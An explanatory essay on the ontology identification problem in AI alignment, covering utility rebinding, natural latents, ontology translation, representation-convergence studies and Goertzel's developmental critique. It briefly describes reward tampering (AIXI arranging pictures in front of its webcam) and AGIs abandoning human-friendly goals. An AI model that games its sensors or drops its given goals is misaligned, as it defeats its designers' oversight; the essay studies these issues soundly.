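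Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through the obvious attempts. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky published much of his writing on AI alignment.) The article starts with AIXI, the ideal agent that de Blanc had used as an example. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict the signals from a sensor such as a webcam. One of these programs might contain a perfect model of every atom in the neighbourhood, but only its output has a known meaning, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds represented in its inner workings. If the programmers instead reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for something to hold pictures in front of the webcam.

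The next attempt limits the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Suppose every hypothesis represents an atom by a number for its element, with 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function can then simply count each 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s, and it works in any universe the agent can consider.

This agent fails when it finds evidence of nuclear physics, as do the other agents with a fixed list of possible worlds. It concludes that the new physics is a simulation and tries to make diamond in the world it imagines outside the simulation.

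Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, described an agent that does adopt the new physics. Its programmers have looked at its first model and written a tool that finds the atoms in it. The agent then develops a model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon there, so every outcome in the new model gets the same score, say 0. Let *p* be the small probability, in the agent's view, that it lives in a universe with fundamental carbon atoms after all, and let *D*(*a*) be the amount of diamond it expects in that universe if it takes action *a*. Then

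EU(*a*) = (1 − *p*) · 0 + *p* · *D*(*a*).

The agent picks the action with the highest *D*(*a*) as long as *p* is above zero, however small. It therefore acts entirely for the sake of a universe it almost certainly doesn't live in. Both the agent with the restricted hypotheses and the one with the broken tool act this way. Arbital notes that an agent that believes only in universes with fundamental carbon behaves exactly like one that cares only about those universes.

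A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons and go on making diamond. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map was arguably a candidate for small finite models, so Arbital's remark presumably concerns agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no list of states to match.

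In this example, it is easy to believe that the goal referred to something real, which still existed after the world model changed. Jewellers sold diamonds before physicists discovered protons, and the discovery did not make the stones disappear. A version of the article on LessWrong defines the aim as an agent that optimises "the same external facts" while its representation of the world changes. On this definition, nuclear physics gives the agent more information about diamond, and an agent that loses interest in diamond after learning nuclear physics has made a mistake.

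Even so, the external facts do not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. The old goal relied on an atomic model that did not distinguish the two. Arbital compares this with how much people should care about chimpanzees. People who value persons, and then learn that minds have parts, have to decide about a creature that has only some of those parts. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would answer the question, perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

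The problem would also appear long before an AI discovered new physics. A realistic agent would not track every atom, but would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If it just found a more efficient way to represent diamond, a tool written for the old representation could stop working.

### Why neither code nor examples settle the reference

To write the goal by hand, the programmers would have to know what diamond ultimately consists of and how the AI will represent it. Modern physics largely meets the first requirement, although physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. It does not help with the second, because a programmer can know all about carbon and still be unable to find it in a model that a machine has learned.

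Soares considered training the AI on examples instead. People can train a program to recognise a cat in a video, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Similarly, the programmers could show the AI many possible outcomes, each labelled with how good it is, and let it learn to rate others. But the learned rule takes structures in the AI's world model as its input, so a rule trained on arrangements of atoms may not be able to rate arrangements of protons.

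The same examples can also fit more than one rule. Soares repeats a parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did well on the test pictures but badly on new ones, because the tank pictures were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, and the program had learned to recognise brightness. Labels that record only carbon atoms and their bonds fit "carbon" and "carbon-12" equally well. More labels of the same kind would not help to distinguish the two rules, because both rules agree on all of them.

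Soares hoped that the AI might reinterpret its examples each time it improved its model. The new model would have to explain the same sensory data as the old one, so the AI could use it to work out what the programmers had been labelling. He thought this approach was promising but needed new ideas before anyone could state it formally. He also expected it to require a better theory of how to build world models with several levels, since most things people care about are much larger than atoms.

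LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, another copy of the Arbital article, discusses making the model easier to read. The designers could restrict the AI to a language of objects and causes, in the hope that its best model would contain a natural category for diamond. The article suggests they might then find that category by its structure, searching for a thing made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each, which shares some of them with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The three kinds are evidently electrons, protons and neutrons. But carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so whoever wrote this pattern into an AI would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that carbon-14 doesn't count as diamond. The pattern also relies on nuclear physics, so it would need replacing if the AI's next model didn't include protons.

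Another option in the article is to define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The article mentions an objection, named after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that a distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the AI, until the most probable cause of the AI's sensory data was whatever that superintelligence wanted.

The AI could also ask its programmers, but then its goal must refer to them. If its old model described them as made of carbon atoms, it has to find them again in a world of quantum fields. It must also know which doubts are worth raising. Soares imagines a machine that is trying to learn what a good human life involves. It asks about wind patterns for a week and differences in elevation for another, and by the time it asks whether the people need brains, the programmers have lost interest.

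Some people doubted that the problem needed separate treatment. In a discussion of *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for research, a writer who worked on ontology identification described a sceptic's intuition. If a method let an AI that shared our concepts model human mistakes correctly, it should also handle mistakes that come from a difference in concepts. The writer mostly agreed, but thought easy versions of the problem were still worth solving because the solutions would help to build machines for concrete physical tasks.

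A later exchange about *Implications of automated ontology identification* made the underlying assumption explicit. Suppose an AI could learn what people mean from a small set of answers to objective questions, and that this required some understanding of human values. One participant asked where the information about values would have come from, since the answers did not contain it. Another replied that it came from the assumption of "a true decision boundary", meaning a correct line between the cases that count and those that do not. If no such line exists for carbon-14, the AI cannot discover one by studying the examples or the world, so someone has to draw it.

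### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a rule to follow rather than a fact to discover. If something valuable turns out to consist of other things, its value transfers to those things by default. The name adapts an old rule in astronomy, "saving the phenomena", which requires a new theory to account for what people already saw. Copernicus's theory, for example, had to explain why the sun appears to rise. Similarly, people who valued happiness should still value it after they learn about neurons.

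Suppose people wanted the world to be warm for its own sake, whether or not they felt it, and then scientists proved that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone might despair and say that heat does not really exist. The article replies that this presents a value judgement as physics. Physicists have shown that heat is not fundamental, but concluding that warm water is worthless requires the further premise that only fundamental heat can matter. The water is as warm as it was before the discovery, and a person who rejects this premise can go on valuing it.

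The rule is harder to apply when the old concept covered several things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of fires, they might decide to value both underlying processes, or decide that the two should never have been grouped together.

It can also matter how a person came to hold a value. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, the article recommends that they go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attach it to the motion of particles. It would be absurd to value whatever is most like caloric instead, perhaps electricity. The article gives similar advice to a person who thought that goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

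But going back can also discard too much. Many people believe that all thinking beings have rights, perhaps partly because of ideas the article describes as factual mistakes, such as the idea that God created all souls equal. The article presents this as an argument for keeping explicit moral theories, along with the counterargument that most such theories are incoherent or evil, without resolving the question. The choice matters for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

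The article concedes that someone who stops caring about warmth has consistent values, and so does someone who now values the motion of particles. A confused person therefore can't choose between the two on consistency alone. The article appeals instead to the intuition that it would not be sensible to end up valuing nothing. This is a weaker claim than the one behind the diamond example, in which an agent that lost interest in diamond had made an error about the world. An agent that stops caring about warmth because of the discovery about heat has broken a recommended rule, but it need not have got any fact wrong.

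The advice also suits people better than AIs, because a person who gives up the caloric theory still has feelings about warmth from before they learned it. An AI whose whole goal is a formula about caloric has nothing earlier to go back to, unless its designers also gave it a way to check what they meant.

### Agents smaller than their world

MIRI's second research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) dealt with systems built by machine learning. One of its eight topics was how to give such systems goals about their environment instead of about their sensory data. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, approached the same problem differently in *Embedded Agency* (2018).

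Demski and Garrabrant contrasted an agent like AIXI, which acts on its world from outside like someone playing a video game, with an agent that is part of the world it acts in. AIXI's list of hypotheses includes the true environment if some program can compute it. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete and exact model of that world, let alone compare many such models. It has to use simplified models at several levels, and it needs some way to keep them consistent.

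The heating agent, for example, will never compute the motion of each of the roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air in a room. Even after it learns molecular physics, it will still plan with rooms, heaters and windows, and will use the finer model only where that helps. Its goal can still be defined in terms of a warm room, but the agent has to keep "room" correctly connected to its finer models while it revises all of them.

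This makes some earlier plans look less realistic. De Blanc had hoped that programmers could translate a utility function into every ontology on a list before switching the agent on. An embedded agent cannot have a complete list, because it will need models that neither it nor its makers have thought of. It also cannot wait to attach its goal to the world until it knows what the world is ultimately made of.

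The approach still assumes that the models describe one world, and that a valued object can remain the same object in all of them. But the object no longer has to be a fixed arrangement of fundamental parts; a room, for example, stays the same room as air moves in and out. Later work on "natural latents" tried to answer whether different agents would pick out the same large-scale objects. Demski and Garrabrant presented these issues as open problems and offered no algorithm for them.

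### What MIRI solved and what it says now

MIRI had more success with a related problem from its 2014 agenda, which was how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove. Garrabrant and colleagues gave a general method in *Logical Induction* (2016), although it is far too slow for practical use. Work on ontology identification produced no comparable result, but it did give researchers reasons to abandon several designs, including goals defined by rewards or camera images and goals tied to one hand-written physics. For utility rebinding, it clearly described how an agent should behave but gave no procedure for producing that behaviour.

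Yudkowsky restated the difficulty for modern machine learning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Developers can adjust a system according to its outputs and the rewards it receives. In his view, nobody knows how to use such adjustments to make the system care about particular things in its environment rather than fairly shallow functions of its own inputs.

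In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main problem arises earlier, because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals, and the systems end up with preferences that nobody chose. The book compares this with human evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. The programmers in the diamond example at least wrote down the right goal, though in terms that later failed. If the book is right, today's developers don't specify their systems' goals in the first place. A new world model might still unsettle such a system's preferences, but a method for preserving them would be of little use to anyone who had wanted different ones.

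MIRI has publicly reported failure, though not specifically on this problem. At the end of 2020 it announced that its leaders thought a mostly private research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations team left later that year. In making that judgement about time, MIRI did not withdraw the assumption behind the diamond example, that the world contains things for a system's goals to be about. Yudkowsky's complaint in *AGI Ruin* still depends on this assumption, since a developer can fail to direct goals at things in the world only if there are such things.

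## Whether different world models share the same concepts

Even if the world contains diamonds and warm rooms, two good models of it may not both have concepts for them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that different theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal parts. If that is common, an agent with a better model has to choose among several translations of its old goal, and nothing in the goal determines which to choose. But if good models of the same world usually contain the same concepts, the agent can find the old concept in the new model and keep pursuing its goal.

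### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each agent uses hidden variables, or latents, to explain what it observes there, as a person might use the temperature of a room to explain two thermometer readings. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

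The guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent satisfies redundancy if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

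Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The two parts of the world both carry the redundant latent, so it belongs to what they have in common, and the mediating latent accounts for everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, so Alice can calculate her latent from his if hers is natural.

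They also prove that no other mediating latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest uncertainty about the latent that remains for someone who knows only one of the two parts. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and one in which mediation holds exactly. If Λ approximately mediates and Λ′ is approximately redundant, then

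H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ.

For example, suppose Alice draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. She flips it in two batches of ten, and her latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because once she knows the kind, the first batch gives her no further information about the second. Redundancy holds approximately, because a batch nearly always reveals the kind, but about one in 670 has five heads and five tails, which fits both kinds equally well. The remaining uncertainty averages about 0.0027 bits, so Bob's latent leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the kind. He might think in terms of how the metal's weight is distributed, or memorise the first batch, and Alice could recover the kind of coin either way. However, if her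 latent also recorded whether the third flip landed heads, she would lose the guarantee, because Bob might have memorised only the second batch, which doesn't include that flip.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias can't be determined exactly from any finite batch. Their redundant variable is the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the median of the first by an average of 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

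### Which goals would carry over

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies directly to goals, although they do not discuss them. If Alice's model is an agent's old one and Bob's is its new one, the theorem guarantees a function from the new latent to the old. This function runs in the same direction as de Blanc's translation map, so the old utilities carry over in the same way. The old latent only has to be redundant, as long as the new one mediates.

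An AI might have the goal of keeping a room warm. Any sizeable portion of the air gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so a new physics that explains why distant portions give similar estimates must contain enough information to recover the temperature. This reasoning does not apply to a goal about the position of one particular molecule, because the rest of the air contains almost no information about that position. It also does not apply to a preference for an original painting over a copy that no test can tell apart from it.

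Diamond is a mixed case. Either half of a stone shows whether it is diamond, so the variable "is diamond" is redundant, and an agent could add up the diamond in many stones. But the theorem guarantees only that the translated variable measures what the old one did. If the old model recognised diamond by how its atoms bond, the translated variable would also count a stone of carbon-14, whether or not the programmers would have wanted that.

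The theorem also requires the two models to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things. This can be hard to meet, because an agent usually changes its model when the old one has predicted something wrongly. In the case of Pärnpuu's witch-hunting machine, medieval and modern models might both predict that illness in one house makes illness next door more likely, and the variable behind that prediction could survive as contagion. But the medieval model also predicted that killing the witch would end the illness. Modern medicine rejects this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the witch has a counterpart in the modern model.

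A small error in bits can also be misleading because it is an average over the situations the agents expect to encounter, and an agent that pursues a goal hard may create unusual ones. Two concepts of a healthy person might give the same result for nearly everyone alive today but differ on the people a powerful AI could produce.

### Translating a network's features into a person's

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) defined a more restricted kind of translation, from the features inside an AI system to the features a person cares about. They represent the person's ontology as a function λ that takes a possible course of events ξ and returns a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The person gives each feature a weight, and R is the list of weights. The value of the whole course of events is the weighted sum

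G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R.

A neural network has its own function λ̂, which returns the activity of its internal units. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ such that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ. If such a matrix exists, the person's values can be expressed exactly in terms of the network's units, because G(ξ) = λ̂(ξ) · (ΨᵀR), where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns exchanged.

Suppose a child likes scary stories and gives scariness a weight of 1. The network has no unit for scariness, but has one for darkness and one for danger. If scariness always equals darkness plus twice the danger, the translation exists, and the child's preference becomes a weight of 1 on darkness and 2 on danger. But if darkness is scary only when there is danger, scariness depends on their product. No weighted sum of the two units can reproduce it, so the translation fails unless another unit represents that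 product.

In practice the weights have to come from human feedback, and people can misjudge what they are shown. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré therefore also consider belief-compatible translations, in which Ψ correctly maps a second set of network features to what the person *believes* is happening. They prove that, if any list of weights is allowed, a belief-compatible translation exists exactly when the network's model can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the person's model allows.

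Even then, the feedback may leave the values uncertain. If an evaluator never notices security holes in the code she reviews, her ratings are equally consistent with her real goal and with one that rewards security holes. One example in which she notices a hole can rule out the wrong goal.

Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, and they assume that a very capable network will have an exact translation. They support this assumption with evidence that networks represent many human concepts linearly, including work on sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They add that the network must be extremely capable, because a person might care whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and a network that cannot determine this has no feature to translate.

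The person's list of features also stays fixed. If the network makes a distinction that affects none of these features, the translation gives it no weight. A designer would want this if the distinction is irrelevant, but a person who came to understand the distinction might start to care about it.

### Experiments on separately trained networks

Whether networks end up with similar internal representations is partly an empirical question. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different tasks and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world.

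Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia in their test. A vision network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each text. For every pair, the researchers found the ten nearest images and the ten nearest texts, and counted how many pairs appeared in both groups. The average overlap is called mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity, here with *k* = 10. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance. The researchers found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision networks.

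Other researchers extended the work in 2025 to the effects of model size, training time and data, and to comparisons with biological vision. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent trend was a statistical artefact. They examined both neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also commonly report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the texts among the images, recalculated the scores, and counted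 a real score as zero unless it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

They applied this control to 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, using the same number of Wikipedia items as the original study. The language models came from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, which are now several years old. With the control, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Agreement between the networks increased on which items were close to one another, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods only.

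That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend. The layers with the highest chance level can determine how much the correction subtracts, even if the best match is in other layers. That chance level can also grow faster with model size than the match improves. In the first LLaMA family, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, using the original study's preprocessing, the corrected trend with language-model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence of representations an open question.

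Similarity between networks' minimum spanning trees, another proposed sign of global convergence, is weaker evidence than it looks. These trees join all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) compared them, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeated the neighbour measure.

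The local agreement may also be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) enlarged the Wikipedia set from 1,024 pairs to a million while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 pairs, but only the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. Two networks might both place a photograph of a terrier among other dogs but differ on which dogs it most resembles.

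Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to this change of scale, because overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports the same stability on a different collection of captioned images. Shorter captions lowered the scores on that collection but hardly changed which kinds of model agreed most.

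Networks can also be similar for reasons unrelated to learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Networks with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, while trained networks had only 0.612. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from a shared architecture, and that training makes the networks more different. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the CKA expected by chance depends on how spread out a network's representations are, and training can change that. The paper also found that trained models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

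Most of these networks classify images or predict text, but the dispute over goals is about agents that predict the effects of their own actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that make such predictions, an area it calls "largely unexplored".

### From similar representations to shared values

A similarity score is an average over a sample of items, such as Wikipedia images, so it can be high even if two networks differ on the few items that matter for a particular goal. To respect consent, for example, an AI needs to distinguish willing agreement from agreement given out of fear, and the two may look almost the same in a photograph or a transcript.

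Neighbour lists also do not show where a concept's boundary lies. Two people can agree that chimpanzees resemble humans more than dogs do, and disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person. Two networks with identical representations could likewise support different rules for what counts as a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similarity scores do not establish what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how the system uses the representation in a task.

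A method that finds shared concepts is not always evidence that they exist. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states that most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that all the data come from one underlying space. If that assumption is wrong, such a method might still return a match.

An agent can have a concept without caring about it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could represent human welfare exactly as people do and give it no weight. If the old and new world models shared concepts, the agent could restate its old goal in the new model, but it would still need a reason to adopt the restated goal.

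The most useful result for MIRI's hope of stable goals would come from studying a single agent before and after it improves its world model. Researchers would choose a concept that a goal depends on, fit a translation using the old model, and test the translation on cases that only the new model distinguishes. The translation would have to remain accurate even when the agent deliberately looks for cases where the translation might fail. Success with concepts such as diamond or temperature would be encouraging, but welfare and consent would be much harder tests.

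The developmental critics' case would be stronger if value concepts regularly split or disappeared as models improved, leaving several translations of the old goal that predicted equally well but led to different actions. This would show that the agent has to settle something its old goal left open, though not that its choice would be an improvement.

Convergence among capable models could support the critics too. The platonic trend concerns similarity among strong networks, whereas an ontological crisis arises when a stronger model replaces a weaker one. If advanced AIs all arrived at the same concepts, but people had stated their goals in different ones, the AIs could translate easily among themselves and still have no exact counterpart for what people had asked for.

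## The developmental critics' case that new understanding brings new goals

With a good translation, an agent would know what its old goal means in its new model of the world. In his 2015 essay, Goertzel objected to the kind of agent that would then keep pursuing that goal. He thought that a mind comes to care about different things as it grows.

### The argument from development

Goertzel described Yudkowsky's ideal AGI as a system that always chooses the actions that best serve its utility function, given its computing power and its model of the environment. It builds that model by making whatever observations serve the same function. Such a system may learn a great deal, but Goertzel saw "no room" in it for a discovery that would make it realise its goals had rested on a "disappointingly limited understanding of the world".

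Children do make discoveries like this. They also learn facts and get better at reaching their goals, but for Goertzel development is "a matter of a mind becoming interested in fundamentally different things". In outline, his argument runs:

1. A mind forms its goals out of its understanding of the world at the time.
2. A mind that keeps learning will find that this understanding was too limited, and that its goals were limited with it. (This is the ontology problem in other words.)
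3. To develop is to become interested in fundamentally different things as a result.
4. Neither the mind itself nor any simpler mind can foresee the new interests, so nobody can write them into its goals beforehand.
5. An AGI built to maximise its original goals, no matter what, cannot acquire such interests.

Therefore, an AGI built in this way will not develop.

De Blanc's programmer makes the same discovery when her agent outgrows the model she wrote its utility function for. But Goertzel does not list de Blanc in the essay's references, and neither do Weinbaum and Veitas in their 2015 paper, which also cites nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The developmental critics seem to have reached the problem independently.

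If developing means taking up new goals, it follows almost directly that an agent that keeps its goals doesn't develop. A MIRI researcher could agree and welcome that result. To turn this into an objection, Goertzel has to show that such an agent lacks something worth having. His claim that it would be less powerful than rivals that were free to change is a separate argument.

Someone can also find a goal limited without giving it up. Suppose a girl wants to protect whales and believes that they are fish. When she learns that they are mammals, she corrects her description and still wants to protect the same animals. If she later loses interest in whales and takes up chess, her goal has changed, but what she learned about whales may have had nothing to do with it. Her limited understanding explains why she corrected her description, but Goertzel needs it to explain why her goal changed.

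Some discoveries make people abandon a goal. A man who collects ivory may stop when he learns how hunters obtain it, because he already cared about cruelty to animals and that concern outweighs his desire to collect. An AI with a single goal would have no other value that could outweigh it.

Yudkowsky's early design let an AI discover more about its goal than Goertzel acknowledged. The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* treats the description of its goal as a hypothesis, and it might discover that its programmers got most of the description wrong. Goertzel knew the document and had praised it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. His later complaint is fair only if he meant that Yudkowsky's AI could never conclude that the goal itself, correctly described, was not worth pursuing.

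### What Goertzel granted

Goertzel nevertheless shared many of his opponents' expectations. The list of their core tenets in his essay has six items:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. A very likely route to it is a machine that improves itself.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine ends up.
4. If people give a human-level AGI human-friendly goals and let it modify itself freely, it will probably stop pursuing them.
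5. Its later goals will most likely have little in common with human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race, since the machine would care no more about people than builders care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four, "partly" with the fifth and "not so much" with the sixth. He said this put him very close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because most people doubt that superintelligence is even possible.

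Goertzel gives weak evidence that Bostrom expects a self-modifying AGI to abandon its goals. In a note he quotes Bostrom's remark that the first superintelligence could well have "non-anthropomorphic final goals", or goals unlike those of people. But a machine can have such goals from the start, so the quotation doesn't show whether Bostrom expected goals to change. His argument for goal-content integrity even gives the machine a reason to keep the goals it has.

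Goertzel doubted that humanity would end, mainly because an AGI would not be a random draw from all possible minds. People would build and teach it, and this would shape its descendants too. He added that humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete, and that far more advanced AGIs might find somewhere else to live and leave humanity alone.

These points suggest that survival is possible, but Goertzel's own argument makes them less reassuring. If no simpler mind can foresee what a developing AGI will care about, people can't foresee that it will care about them. Goertzel largely accepted this. He thought nobody had a rational basis for estimating the odds of disaster, and he said his belief that pursuing AGI would do more good than harm was an intuition he could not prove.

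### The comparison with children

In Goertzel's account of childhood, some parts of a child's DNA become active only once the child has grown in certain ways, and these parts then interact with the outside world. Other people teach the child new things based on what it already seems to know, and the child encounters new problems in the physical world as it becomes able to notice them.

An opponent of this account has an obvious reply. A boy who finds love stories dull at eight may find them absorbing at fourteen. He has learned something about love by then, but puberty probably explains more of the change than any lesson. An AI has no DNA and goes through no puberty, so if it received the same lessons, it might understand love stories perfectly and still have no interest in them.

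Goertzel thought that an AGI could develop through its own learning and self-organisation, together with information from outside. He expected "emergent dynamics" to play the role that DNA plays in a child's development. Yudkowsky distrusts the word "emergence" because he thinks people use it for things they have not yet explained. His suspicion is justified here, because Goertzel names a possible source of new interests but does not describe how a system that wanted one thing would begin to want another.

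Inherited machinery also leads children to familiar goals. Parents can't predict whether their daughter will become a chemist, but they can be fairly sure that she will want friends, because nearly everyone with human DNA does. An AI that developed without this inheritance would have no particular reason to end up with similar goals.

Designers could build their own triggers into an AGI, so that it took an interest in play at one stage and in science at the next. Its interests would change according to a fixed plan, which a single utility function could describe by rewarding play until the AGI has learned certain things and science afterwards. Goertzel granted that some utility function might fit the behaviour of any finite system, but compared the exercise to adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their theory fit the motions of the planets. He had a point that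 such a description explains little. Still, the example shows that an AGI could keep its original goals, in the formal sense, and become interested in new things, provided that its designers foresaw them. Goertzel's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that nobody can foresee them.

In his practical work, he relied on stages that people could foresee. He thought about the progress of Novamente, an earlier AI system of his, much as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought about children's mental growth, as a series of stages. A version of Piaget's theory for AI systems, with Novamente as its example, had four stages, called infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. These described which problems a system could solve and how it controlled its own reasoning, so they concerned its abilities more than its goals.

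In 2008 Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj applied the idea of stages to morality in a paper on the ethical development of AGI systems, which they presented at the AGI-08 workshop where Omohundro gave his talk. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel asked which principles people should instil in an AGI at an early stage. They suggested that an ethical intelligence should ideally act on a logically coherent system of principles, and should encounter examples of them in its own experience. Goertzel and Pitt recommended teaching an AGI ethics in a way that suits its stage of development, and giving it a stable, hierarchical goal system.

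Teachers can plan such stages only if they know roughly how the pupil will develop. Goertzel's answer in his 2015 essay was that explicit goals may help an AGI through its early stages, but he expected a superintelligent AGI to leave them behind. His advice on teaching therefore applies while people still understand the AGI, whereas his argument about development is mostly about what happens later.

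### Intelligence before there is a goal

Weinbaum and Veitas, whose theory lies behind this argument, objected that the usual definition of intelligence takes an agent's goal as given, and asked how the agent comes to have one. They considered giving it a "universal goal", general enough to include every other. But anything the agent did for one part of this goal would harm another. An agent needs a particular point of view, from which some situations are better than others, before it can act intelligently. They thought that forming this point of view also takes a kind of intelligence.

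Weinbaum and Veitas call the formation of an individual "individuation", a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. One of their examples is an argument between two people. One of them may come to understand the other and change her mind, or the disagreement may deepen until they fight. If they settle some point, they have a shared position that both will rely on in future, though their remaining disagreements may upset it again. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that nobody can deduce the outcome from the two people's initial views, or predict it from earlier arguments between other people.

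In their theory, what has already formed limits what can happen next, which may in turn change what has formed. They compare this with a computer program that treats its own code as data, so when it changes that data, it also changes what it will do later.

Sense-making is the process by which a world of separate objects, with relations between them, takes shape for a mind. On this view, an ontology is a product of sense-making. De Blanc started with two complete lists of states and looked for a map between them, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to know how a mind arrives at such a list. They mention in a footnote that development can involve the breakdown of something already built, as when a theory that explains more observations replaces an old one. Such a breakdown sets off an ontological crisis, but they present it as a normal part of growing more intelligent.

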